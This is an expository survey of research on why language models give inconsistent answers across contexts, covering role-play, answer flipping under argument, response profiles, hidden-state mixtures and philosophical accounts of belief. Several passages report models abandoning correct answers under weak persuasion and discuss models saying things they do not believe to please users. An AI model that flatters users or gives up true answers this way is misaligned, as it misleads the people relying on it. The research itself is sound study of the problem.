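# Context-dependent and apparently inconsistent beliefs in language models and other agents

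## What counts as an inconsistent belief

An agent has apparently inconsistent beliefs when it affirms a claim in one setting and denies it in another. A witness may tell the police one thing and the court another, and a survey respondent may change an answer when the wording changes. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also do this, and experimenters can repeat the conditions exactly. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree over what such an agent believes, if anything. One way to make progress is to record how probable each answer is in each context, where the context is everything that precedes and surrounds a question, including instructions, earlier conversation and wording. Experiments can then test whether that record predicts what the agent does in a new context.

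Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, is a convenient first case because several research groups have asked it factual questions under different conditions. It does well when a user asks plainly, getting at least four in five questions right on MMLU, a standard exam-style test covering 57 subjects.

A language model that affirms that the Earth orbits the Sun will assert the opposite when a user has it play Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use this example to introduce their experiments in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They ran their main tests on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical characters. Given only a written description of a character's identity, era and limits of knowledge, the model answered in character every time they asked about its name, birthplace or occupation.

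Models also change their answers when shown an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked a model MMLU questions. After each correct answer, they showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had been instructed to write in a separate session, and asked again. Llama 3.3 70B gave up the right answer 75.8% of the time. The argument's length made little difference (76.6% for one sentence, 79.3% for ten). In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried to persuade a model over four turns on yes/no factual questions. By the end, the model had switched from the right answer to the wrong one on about 55% of them.

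Llama 3.3 70B flips unusually often. In the same test by Nikeghbal and colleagues, GPT-5.1 flipped 23.4% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B 17.5%. But the pattern also appears in strong models and on familiar questions. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) found that some models firmly rejected "The Earth is flat" at the start of a long exchange and asserted it later.

### How a model turns context into an answer

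A language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark), given the text so far. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model assigns "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. In each layer, attention updates the lists by moving information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each list separately. The prediction depends only on the last token's list at the last layer, so anything in the context that affects the prediction has to reach that position. Attention carries information there from an instruction at the top of the conversation to play Aristotle, just as it does from the question itself.

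A program produces an answer by picking one token, appending it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. The pick is usually random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" 0.2. Then on average one run in five produces "No", and two independent runs disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), though neither the model nor the context has changed. The first pick becomes part of the context for everything after it, so after "No", the most likely continuation is usually a defence of "No".

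Temperature is the setting that controls this randomness. At temperature $T$, the program raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With $T = 1$ the split stays at 0.8 to 0.2, and with $T = 0.5$ it becomes 0.94 to 0.06. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Nikeghbal and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0, so random sampling cannot explain why Llama flips.

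However, temperature 0 hides how far the probability moved. On a yes/no question, the answer flips whether the probability of the right answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 or from 0.99 to 0.01. Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring the size of the change. After each persuasive message, they asked the model a side question, recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its first token, and left the side question out of the later conversation. But their headline scores still count only reversals.

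### Weights, instance and persona

The probabilities come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, developers feed the model passages of text and nudge the weights so that the actual next token would have been more probable. In post-training they adjust the weights again, typically towards answers that human raters prefer. After that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, each new conversation starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier prompts. (A chatbot with a "memory" feature puts saved text back into the context.)

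An instance is the fixed weights together with the text currently in the context. Two people who question Llama 3.3 70B at the same moment use the same weights but separate instances, so an argument one of them makes doesn't affect the other's answers.

A persona is a character that a model's text expresses in a given context, with its own apparent beliefs and manner. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain that personas arise because predicting human writing well requires modeling the people in it. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to track Linda's beliefs about the situation separately from David's. Post-training then refines one character in particular, the Assistant, which users normally meet. Marks and colleagues freely attribute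 beliefs to the Assistant, as a reader would to Linda, but consider it fraught to attribute them to the underlying network.

If they are right, a model answers as a persona even when the question doesn't assign it one. Its answer to such a question may still be the best guide to what it represents as true, but that claim needs evidence beyond the absence of an assigned persona.

There is no agreement on which of these things holds the beliefs. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around the instance, the model or the persona. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers prefers a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of one conversation, and credits it with "quasi-beliefs". The choice affects how many contradictions there are to explain. If the answer is "yes" in one conversation and "no" in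 another, the same weights produced both answers, but neither instance has contradicted itself.

### Disposition, belief and credence

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way if certain circumstances arise. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A model's weights determine a probability for every next token after every possible context, so fixed weights fix all of the model's dispositions, even when its answers differ between contexts. For example, a model can have one stable disposition to affirm that the Earth moves when asked plainly and to deny it when answering as Aristotle.

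To believe a claim is to take it to be true, and on the functional view that most of this research adopts, a belief has several functions at once. Sokol and colleagues look at whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of internal measurements and behaviour under challenge, and do not claim that models literally have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four requirements for it: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

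A representation can meet each of these requirements to a greater or lesser degree. So an agent can partially believe something without being unsure of it, for example if the representation guides its assertions but not its inferences.

Some critics reject the whole inquiry, arguing that a language model only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. This reply seems to answer the objection in principle, but it leaves open whether any given model has states that function as beliefs.

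Credence is degree of belief in a claim, a number from 0 to 1. With people, researchers can get at it through bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows thinks rain the more likely. To get an actual number, an experimenter can ask for a forecast $x$ and pay $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim turns out true and $1-x^2$ if it turns out false. For a person with credence $p$ the expected payment is

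$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2,$$

whose slope in $x$ is $2(p-x)$. The payment therefore peaks at $x = p$, and a person who wants money does best by reporting honestly. This method fails with a language model, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, because the model cannot receive the payment and may not care about money anyway.

Next-token probabilities can be evidence about a model's credences, but the two are different quantities, so reading off the probabilities is no substitute for using bets. For example, a model playing Aristotle might give 0.95 to "No" when someone asks whether the Earth moves. The 0.95 would then measure how likely Aristotle is to say no. Conversely, a forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 may answer "probably" every time.

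### Four things that go by the name of inconsistency

The simplest kind of inconsistent belief is a pair of contradictory claims made at the same time, at least one of which must be false. For example, a speaker might say in a single reply, and in a single voice, that the Earth orbits the Sun and that the Sun orbits the Earth. "At the same time" is clear enough for people. For a model, it depends on whether we mean one conversation or the weights, since the same weights may be running thousands of conversations in the same second.

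*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents a change in belief over time as a move from $p(y \mid x)$ to $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the text that has accumulated in between. These two probabilities can differ without conflict, just as a person's estimate of the chance of rain can change after they look at the sky. The change is a fault only if $c$ doesn't give a good enough reason for it. Llama's reversals under argument are changes of this kind, and whether they are faults depends on how much a bad argument for a wrong answer should count.

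An agent's actions can also conflict with its stated beliefs. Geng and colleagues test for this by giving a model tools and a task in which its choice implies a position. For example, a model that says it supports veganism might choose a restaurant that isn't vegan. Such a mismatch is hard to interpret on its own because an action depends on more than one belief. The model may also believe that the vegan restaurant is too expensive.

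Finally, an agent's credences can be incoherent, meaning that together they break the rules of probability. Suppose an agent has credence 0.7 that a claim is true and 0.5 that it is false. No two of its statements contradict each other, but the credences sum to 1.2 instead of 1. Given these credences, the agent should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 for a certain return of $1.

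The first kind of inconsistency can also occur without the last. An author may assign a probability of 0.99 to each of 300 independent claims in a book and still expect a mistake somewhere, since the chance that all 300 are true is only about 5%. "I stand by every sentence" and "there is surely an error in here" sound contradictory, but the credences behind them are coherent.

### Innocent explanations

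Before anyone concludes that an agent has conflicting beliefs, there are more ordinary explanations to check:

- Random sampling can produce opposite answers from identical probabilities.
- The second context may contain new evidence, so that a different answer is what a reasonable agent should give.
- The agent may have understood the question differently, for instance as a question about what an argument supports when the experimenter meant to ask what is true.
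- The text may portray a different speaker, whose views are the ones it expresses.
- The report may depart from the belief, as when people give a survey the answer that sounds respectable.

Excluding all five explanations in one experiment is difficult. Nikeghbal and colleagues dealt with sampling and deliberately left out the usual social pressure ("I think you're wrong"). But they introduced each argument with the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct", which a reader could take as a statement that the first answer was wrong, or as a request to report which answer the reasoning supports. When they added a note that the model itself had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, Llama's flip rate rose from 75.8% to 80.4%. The arguments were unchanged, so their content can't fully explain the flips. The explanations also overlap. For example, a long conversation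 may itself cue a role. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tentatively offers this explanation for reversals in what a model internally represents as factual.

Apparent contradictions have four main competing explanations. The simplest is that the agent has one belief and expresses it noisily, so its answers vary around a stable centre. The persona account assigns the beliefs to different characters, so the Assistant and Aristotle disagree much as two people would. A third account is that a single mind has several separate belief states, each of which guides it only in some circumstances. The most deflationary account is that the agent has no full belief, and either believes the claim only in part or merely has dispositions to respond.

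## Describing an agent by its probabilities of response

All four explanations have to account for how often an agent gives each answer in each context. One proposal is to treat those frequencies as a summary of the agent's dispositions. The agent's response profile consists of one probability distribution for each context $c$, which gives the probability $P(r \mid c)$ of every response $r$ in that context.

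For a language model with fixed weights and a fixed temperature, the next-token probabilities determine the whole profile, because multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in a reply gives the probability of that reply.

Psychologists describe people similarly when they summarise a personality as a set of if-then patterns, such as "friendly if praised, hostile if corrected". Dzhafarov (2021), in *Contents, Contexts, and Basics of Contextuality*, labels every answer with both the question and the context. In his example, an experimenter asks randomly chosen people whether they would like an overseas vacation this summer and whether they are wary of catching Covid-19. Some people get the vacation question first and others second, so two questions produce four distributions of answers. The experimenter could also count the time of day or the tone of voice as part of the context,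 or ignore them. Both choices are legitimate, but they produce different profiles. No experimenter can repeat a person's context exactly, so a human profile always averages over unrecorded circumstances, and usually over many people as well.

### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

A response probability, $P(\text{response} \mid \text{context})$, describes what the agent does. A credence, $P(\text{claim} \mid \text{evidence})$, is how likely the agent takes a claim to be, given what it knows. A third probability, $P(\text{belief state} \mid \text{context})$, is how likely a context is to put the agent in one belief state rather than another.

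When a response is itself a probability, the probability stated is distinct from the probability of giving that response. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models of its time for the probability of events such as rain on a randomly selected day in England in 2025. They sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. Suppose a model replies "0.6" four times and "0.5" once. Then 0.6 is a stated credence, while four in five is an estimate of how often the model states it. In the study, replies to the same prompt did vary, most of all when their average was near the middle of the scale.

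Two agents can have the same response probabilities but different beliefs. Suppose each answers "yes" half the time when asked whether it will rain tomorrow. The first always has a credence of 0.5 and picks an answer at random. The second is nearly certain of rain on half of the occasions and nearly certain of a dry day on the rest. On any given occasion, the second would accept some bets that risk a lot to win a little, which the first would refuse.

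### Why a profile alone explains nothing

Any agent whose responses have probabilities has a response profile, including a coin or an untrained language model with random weights. If an agent affirms a claim in one context and denies it in another, its profile has different entries for the two contexts. This kind of description fits any behaviour, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation of the behaviour over another.

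Adding a hidden belief doesn't help unless something restricts how the belief produces answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) points out that a single real number can encode arbitrary behaviour if the mapping from the number to the responses is flexible enough. For example, the digits of 0.10110 could stand for "yes, no, yes, yes, no" to five unrelated questions. Calling that number a degree of belief would add nothing to the list of answers.

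A profile is informative if a much shorter description can reproduce it, if part of it predicts the agent's responses in untested contexts, or if its entries all follow from one joint distribution. A profile can meet one of these conditions but not another.

### Short profiles

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, tested whether the profiles of language models have a short description. They arranged each profile as a table with a row for each preceding text and columns for possible continuations. The entries are logarithms of probabilities, adjusted so that they average zero over the possible next tokens. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. A 1,000-by-1,000 table has a million entries, but if its rank is 10, about 20,000 numbers are enough to reproduce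 it (10 for each row and 10 for each column).

The tables of trained models were approximately low-rank. Golowich and colleagues found that the contribution of the $i$-th basic pattern was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ about 0.54 for OLMo-7b, an open model. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, a fixed number of patterns gives a good approximation however large the table becomes. Below 0.5, the number needed for a close approximation grows in proportion to the table. For the smaller OLMo-1b before any training, $\alpha$ was about 0.37, so the model acquires the short description in training, and the table's layout does not guarantee it. But 0.54 is only a little above the threshold, and the experiments used at most 10,000 texts for the rows, so extending the result to all possible contexts is an extrapolation.

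Golowich and colleagues also used the pattern to generate text. They expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of other prompts' rows, then wrote a continuation of the target prompt by combining the model's predictions for the others. The continuations were mostly coherent, and they reflected information from the target prompt even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense. However, to find the weights, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by other continuations. The procedure therefore predicts new responses in a context the experimenter has already sampled, which is easier than predicting responses in an untried one.

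Golowich and colleagues prove that a profile's table has rank at most $d$ at every point in the text exactly when a simple machine with $d$ hidden numbers, updated after each token, can produce the same probabilities. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes this machine as a simple latent-variable model. The proof doesn't show that the hidden numbers are beliefs, and they could just as well track grammar, topic or tone.

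### Predicting responses in new contexts

Smolin and Wilder put a much stronger restriction on the hidden quantity. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: medical records, transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and descriptions of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions that depended on one unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some questions asked how likely this was, and others asked for a decision. Their hypothesis was that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief about that case, lay behind all 16 answers. For a yes/no decision $j$, they assumed

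$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$. Each question gets only two adjustable numbers, and the probability of "yes" has to rise with $z$. This rules out the trick of hiding a list of answers in the digits.

They then estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a harder test, they fitted the formula on two domains and two ways of phrasing the decision, and predicted decisions in the third domain with the third phrasing. For the best models, the predictions still explained about 60–80% of the variation, but for weaker models they got much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

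This result answers the charge that a profile merely redescribes the data. It covers a limited range of contexts, though.

Smolin and Wilder changed the question and kept the facts of the case the same. They did not argue with the model or ask it to play a character, so their results don't show whether one number would also describe the model's answers when it plays Aristotle.

Other profiles predict poorly after even a tiny change in context. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had five fairly small open models fill a blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun, as in "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." In some runs, they first showed the models a sentence about the customer's car that used "her" or "his" for the customer. That pronoun carries no information about the mechanic's gender,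 but it strongly shifted the answers, usually towards the same gender. Without the extra sentence, four models' choices correlated with how feminine people judge each role to be. When the sentence was added, the correlation remained only in Llama 3.1 8B, and only after a masculine pronoun.

Measurements of these models on isolated sentences would have been a poor guide to their behaviour in longer texts. That behaviour still followed a pattern, because in most of the models the gender of the irrelevant pronoun became the best single predictor of the answer. Choosing a pronoun is very different from having a belief about a mechanic, so the experiment is better evidence about response profiles than about what the models take to be true.

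### How fixed dispositions produce opposite answers

Suppose an agent can be in any of several hidden states $s$, and that the context affects which state it is in but not how it answers once it is there. Then

$$P(\text{yes} \mid c) = \sum_s P(s \mid c)\, P(\text{yes} \mid s).$$

This is a mixture: the agent's answers are an average over its states, weighted by how likely each state is in that context. Take two states, A and B, which produce "yes" with probability 0.95 and 0.10. If a plain question puts the agent in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.1, then

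$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.10 = 0.865.$$

If a second context makes the weights 0.2 and 0.8, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.10 = 0.27.$$

The agent usually affirms the claim in the first context and usually denies it in the second. Its dispositions, including its disposition to enter each state in each context, stay the same throughout.

The formula limits how the agent can respond only because the context can change the weights but not $P(\text{yes} \mid s)$. If the context could change both, the formula would reduce to the law of total probability, which is true of any states (and which researchers use to test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other). With the restriction, the agent in the example must say "yes" between 10% and 95% of the time in any context.

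The same weights must also work for every other question. Suppose the probability of affirming a second claim is 0.20 in A and 0.70 in B. If the agent affirms the first claim 61% of the time in a new context, the weight on A must be 0.6, because $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.61$. The agent should then affirm the second claim 40% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.70$). A very different rate would be evidence against the two-state account.

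The low-rank result from Golowich and colleagues doesn't show that a model switches between a few states. A mixture of $k$ states produces a table of rank at most $k$, but only if the entries are probabilities. The table they studied contains logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms, so this bound doesn't apply.

### What the hidden state might be

The mixture formula does not specify what $s$ is. It could be a persona or a fragment, meaning one of several separate belief states in a single agent. (The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo use "access tables" to list the information an agent can use for each purpose.) It could also be one of two readings of an ambiguous question, in which case the agent's beliefs need not differ.

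With a language model, $s$ can be text that the model has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The reasoning is a hidden state to someone who sees only the case and the final number, but part of the context to someone who reads the whole transcript.

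Experimenters can also use this branching design to distinguish a mixture of states from a single undecided state. Suppose states A and B are equally likely, so the overall rate of "yes" is 52.5%. Two independent answers from the same state will both be "yes" about 46% of the time (the average of $0.95^2$ and $0.10^2$). An agent with only one state and the same overall rate would give two "yes" answers about 28% of the time. For this comparison, the experimenter must hold the state fixed and keep the first answer out of the context for the second.

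Even a successful hidden-state account may explain very little. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, prove that a set of yes/no answers has a joint distribution exactly when some hidden variable makes the answers independent of one another, meaning that once the variable is known, one answer carries no further information about the rest. But the variable they construct for the proof only restates the answers, since it has a separate value for every combination of them, or 65,536 values for 16 questions. Suppes and Zanotti consider it too artificial to be of much scientific interest.

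### Three questions asked in pairs

Some patterns of answers have no joint distribution. The simplest example comes from a parable by the mathematician Ernst Specker, retold in *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010). A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which contain a gem. The suitor must then open two boxes that he predicted to be both full or both empty. One always turns out full and the other empty. No arrangement of gems could make this happen for every pair, since at least two of the three boxes must be alike.

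Now replace the boxes with three yes/no questions, and suppose that an experimenter can ask only two of them at a time. If the agent has a fixed answer to each question, there are eight possible sets of answers. In two of them, all three answers are the same and no pair disagrees. In the other six, one answer differs from the other two, so exactly two of the three pairs disagree. Let $d_{12}$, $d_{13}$ and $d_{23}$ be the rates at which the answers to each pair disagree. Then

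$$d_{12} + d_{13} + d_{23} \le 2.$$

The inequality still holds if the agent has different fixed answers on different occasions, because an average of zeros and twos cannot exceed 2. A joint distribution gives the weights for such an average over the eight sets of answers.

Suppose the experimenter finds a disagreement rate of 0.8 for each pair. The three rates sum to 2.4, so neither fixed answers nor a random mixture of them could have produced the data. If the rates are equal, fixed answers allow at most two-thirds per pair. The seer's boxes disagree every time, for a sum of 3.

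The limit of 2 still applies if the agent's hidden state fixes only the probability of each answer, provided the agent draws its answers independently given that state. A joint distribution then exists by Suppes and Zanotti's theorem, and the limit follows from it.

Suppes and Zanotti state the inequality in terms of correlations. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as −1, and each is equally likely, the correlation between two answers is $1 - 2d$. The three correlations must then sum to at least −1, but disagreement rates of 0.8 give three correlations of −0.6, which sum to −1.8. They also derive a second condition, which is equivalent to requiring that no disagreement rate exceed the sum of the other two. For example, if the answers to questions 1 and 2 differ 5% of the time, and so do the answers to 2 and 3, then the answers to 1 and 3 can differ at most 10% of the time. When "yes" and "no"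 are equally likely for every question, data that meet both conditions always have a joint distribution.

### When one question changes the answer to another

The argument assumes that asking one question does not alter the answer to another. As Liang and colleagues note, the seer could get his result by cheating, using a hidden mechanism under the table to move gems in and out of the closed boxes. An agent can do the equivalent by answering the first question at random and then giving the opposite answer to the second, so that the answers to every pair of questions disagree and the sum is 3.

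A language model could easily behave like this, because its first answer is in the context when it produces the second. Asking each question in a separate instance removes the first answer's influence on the second, but it makes the test useless. Separate runs from the same starting text are independent, so their answers have a joint distribution and cannot exceed the limit.

The influence can also work through the hidden state. In the mixture formula, the context includes which questions the experimenter asks, so the weights may depend on the pair. If questions 1 and 2 together put the agent in one state and questions 1 and 3 put it in another, any disagreement rates are possible. A sum of 2.4 would therefore rule out a single stock of answers that stays the same whatever the experimenter asks, but the agent could still have several belief states, with the questions affecting which one it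 is in.

An obvious check is to compare how often each question gets "yes" when it is paired with different questions. Dzhafarov considers it often unrealistic to assume that these rates will be equal for people. In his example, a reminder of the pandemic may well make a vacation less appealing. Cervantes and Dzhafarov (2017) say in *Snow Queen is Evil and Beautiful* that all earlier attempts to apply such tests in psychology failed because the data grossly violated this assumption. Equal rates don't prove independence, since the agent that always contradicts its first answer says "yes" half the time to every question in every pairing.

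Dzhafarov's own method allows for these shifts. If 60% of people want a vacation when that question comes first and 40% when it comes second, then the answers in the two orders must differ at least 20% of the time under any joint distribution. He calculates this minimum for each question, then checks whether one joint distribution can reproduce the observed pairs of answers without exceeding any of the minimums. If none can, he calls the data contextual. Contextuality in this sense is narrower than context-dependence, since the vacation answers depend on context either way. *True Contextuality Beats Direct Influences in Human Decision Making* (2018) reports no contextuality in a large body of survey data on question order. The data could be explained by supposing that each answer depends on its own question and that the first question influences the second answer.

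Kumar and colleagues applied the method to their pronoun data and found contextuality in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, depending on the model. They conclude that in these cases the model constructs its gender bias anew in each context, rather than having a stable bias that the context shifts. That is true of the bias measured on isolated sentences, but it doesn't follow that the model's dispositions are unstable, since the same fixed weights produced every answer. The result also depended on the order of the pronouns in the prompt's list of options. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs were contextual when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% were when the feminine pronoun did.

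## The case for one belief behind varied answers, and the case against

Smolin and Wilder predicted many of a model's answers about a case from a single hidden number. Interpretationists hold that this kind of predictive success justifies calling the hidden state a belief. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. On this view, very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and a system need not be conscious or intelligent to have them.

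The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the method behind this view the intentional stance. An observer treats something as if it were a rational agent, works out which beliefs and goals would make sense of its behaviour, and predicts that it will act on them. People do this casually with machines, as when they complain that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. But a watch's behaviour is so simple that a mechanical explanation works just as well. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) therefore ask whether a language model's behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires best explain it.

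Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Someone who takes an umbrella to work may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect sunshine and want to return the umbrella to a colleague. An observer has to look at what else she does to find out which.

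### How one belief can produce two answers

Interpretationists can therefore explain contradictory answers without attributing a second belief to the system. Some of the variation may be noise, as when a person who knows the answer misspeaks. The context may also change what the system is trying to do. A model that believes the Earth moves could say so when trying to inform someone and deny it when trying to imitate Aristotle.

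Suppose a model has credence $p$ in a claim. It values a true answer at 1, a false answer at 0, and agreement with the user at $w$. If the user has said that the claim is false, "yes" has an expected value of $p$ and "no" has an expected value of $(1-p) + w$. The model does better to say "no" whenever

$$w > 2p - 1.$$

With $p = 0.9$, it will say "yes" to a user who has expressed no opinion. If $w$ is more than 0.8, it will say "no" to a user who denies the claim, even though its credence is still 0.9.

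A large enough $w$ can explain any reversal, but we can make the explanation testable by requiring $w$ to stay the same across questions. With $w = 0.5$, the model should abandon every claim in which its credence is below 0.75 and keep those above. If it abandoned its answer about the capital of France but defended its date for an obscure treaty, that would count against the explanation.

### Is the behaviour too unstable?

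Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. A slight change in wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies.

One interpretationist reply is that the model has a stable underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Unstable answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. This fits flattery better than role-play, since a user who asks the model to play Aristotle isn't deceived. But when Nikeghbal and colleagues told Llama that it had written the opposing argument itself, it gave way slightly more often, which a wish to please the user doesn't obviously predict. An interpretationist could add a wish to agree with one's own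 past reasoning, but every extra goal makes the explanation easier to fit to the results and less informative.

The other reply is that every session with a model creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. The agent in a chess session has the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, and attributing that goal to it explains its moves well. But this reply gives up on finding one belief behind the varied answers. It also doesn't explain reversals within a conversation, like those that Huang and colleagues produced in four turns.

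A model also has to do enough for talk of goals to be useful. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that producing text is enough in principle, because we can imagine a person who acts only through text and still has beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player refuses. An early version of ChatGPT made higher offers after it had played the other role. This change in behaviour with context is weak evidence of planning.

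Coding agents are a stronger case. They break a task into steps, write code, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails, and it is natural to explain this by their goals and their beliefs about the code. However, the user sets the goals, and each session usually carries nothing over from the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that training, system prompts and user instructions all shape the agent's behaviour at once, with no clear ranking. They leave the question open. That seems right to me only in the sense that behaviour so far fits both descriptions.

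### Looking for the belief inside the model

The same answer can come from different combinations of belief and goal, so it would help to measure the belief separately. To do this, Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, in effect a tag on each sentence, and they give four conditions the tag must meet to count as a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the tags to be mostly right on questions where a capable model should have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. The test can only use settled questions, which excludes whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct. But on settled questions, the true claims are largely the same ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a tag for either of those properties would also pass.

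*Coherence* here means more than obeying the rules of probability. The tag must also work for combinations of sentences, and it must stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same tag, which an experimenter can check without knowing where the cup is.

*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the tags to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein include it partly for practical reasons. If researchers needed a new method for every subject, they couldn't find out what a model believes about subjects they hadn't already studied.

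*Use* requires the tag to help determine the output in the way a belief would. Researchers can test this by altering the relevant activations and checking whether the answers change accordingly. The output need not be true, because a liar also relies on beliefs about what is true.

Of the conditions, coherence is the one that context-dependence most directly threatens. If rewording a sentence reverses its tag, the tag doesn't express a single view of the world. Herrmann and Levinstein found this fault in two earlier methods of measuring beliefs, which failed on sentences containing negations. But a reversed answer doesn't by itself violate the conditions, because they apply to the tag. A model playing Aristotle could deny that the Earth moves while still tagging "The Earth moves" as true throughout the conversation.

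The tag might fail the use condition if it had no effect in some contexts. Suppose that altering it changes the model's plain answers but never what the model says as Aristotle. It would then function as a belief only in the plain answers. The tag might also fail the uniformity condition if reading it requires a different method for each persona. It is less likely to fail the accuracy condition, unless the tags themselves become false when the persona speaks.

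The conditions are less strict about changes over time. On the standard Bayesian view, an agent who learns $E$ should move from its old credences $P_0$ to

$$P_1(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid E).$$

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model must meet any such requirement to have beliefs. A tag that changes after the user presents new evidence therefore counts as coherent, even if the answers before and after the evidence contradict each other.

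Some dependence on context may even be necessary for belief. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people ought to change a belief when they get strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. It follows that a state isn't a belief if the system can't revise it in response to evidence. To the objection that a model with fixed weights can't make such revisions, Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from the text in their context, although they lose what they learned when the session ends. If this is right, a model whose answers never varied with context would be a worse candidate for belief than one whose answers sometimes did.

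### Between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that to have a belief is to have a pattern of dispositions robustly, across a wide variety of situations, and that internal tags matter only insofar as they support that pattern. For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair.

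The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A believer may keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of a new pair of dungarees, or wear dungarees herself to put off an unwanted suitor. Such exceptions don't count against her having the belief. But someone who reliably has some of the dispositions and lacks others, without such an excuse, is in between believing and not believing.

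Being in between differs from having a credence of 0.5. Someone in between might flatly predict rain to a neighbour and then leave the washing outside.

Role-play hardly counts against belief on this account, since Schwitzgebel treats preparing for an acting performance as an unusual circumstance that can mask a person's dispositions. Giving up a correct answer after a one-sentence argument is harder to excuse. By that measure, Llama 3.3 70B is further from believing its exam answers than GPT-5.1, which gave way much less often. (Of course, an exam answer that a model merely guessed was never a good candidate for belief.)

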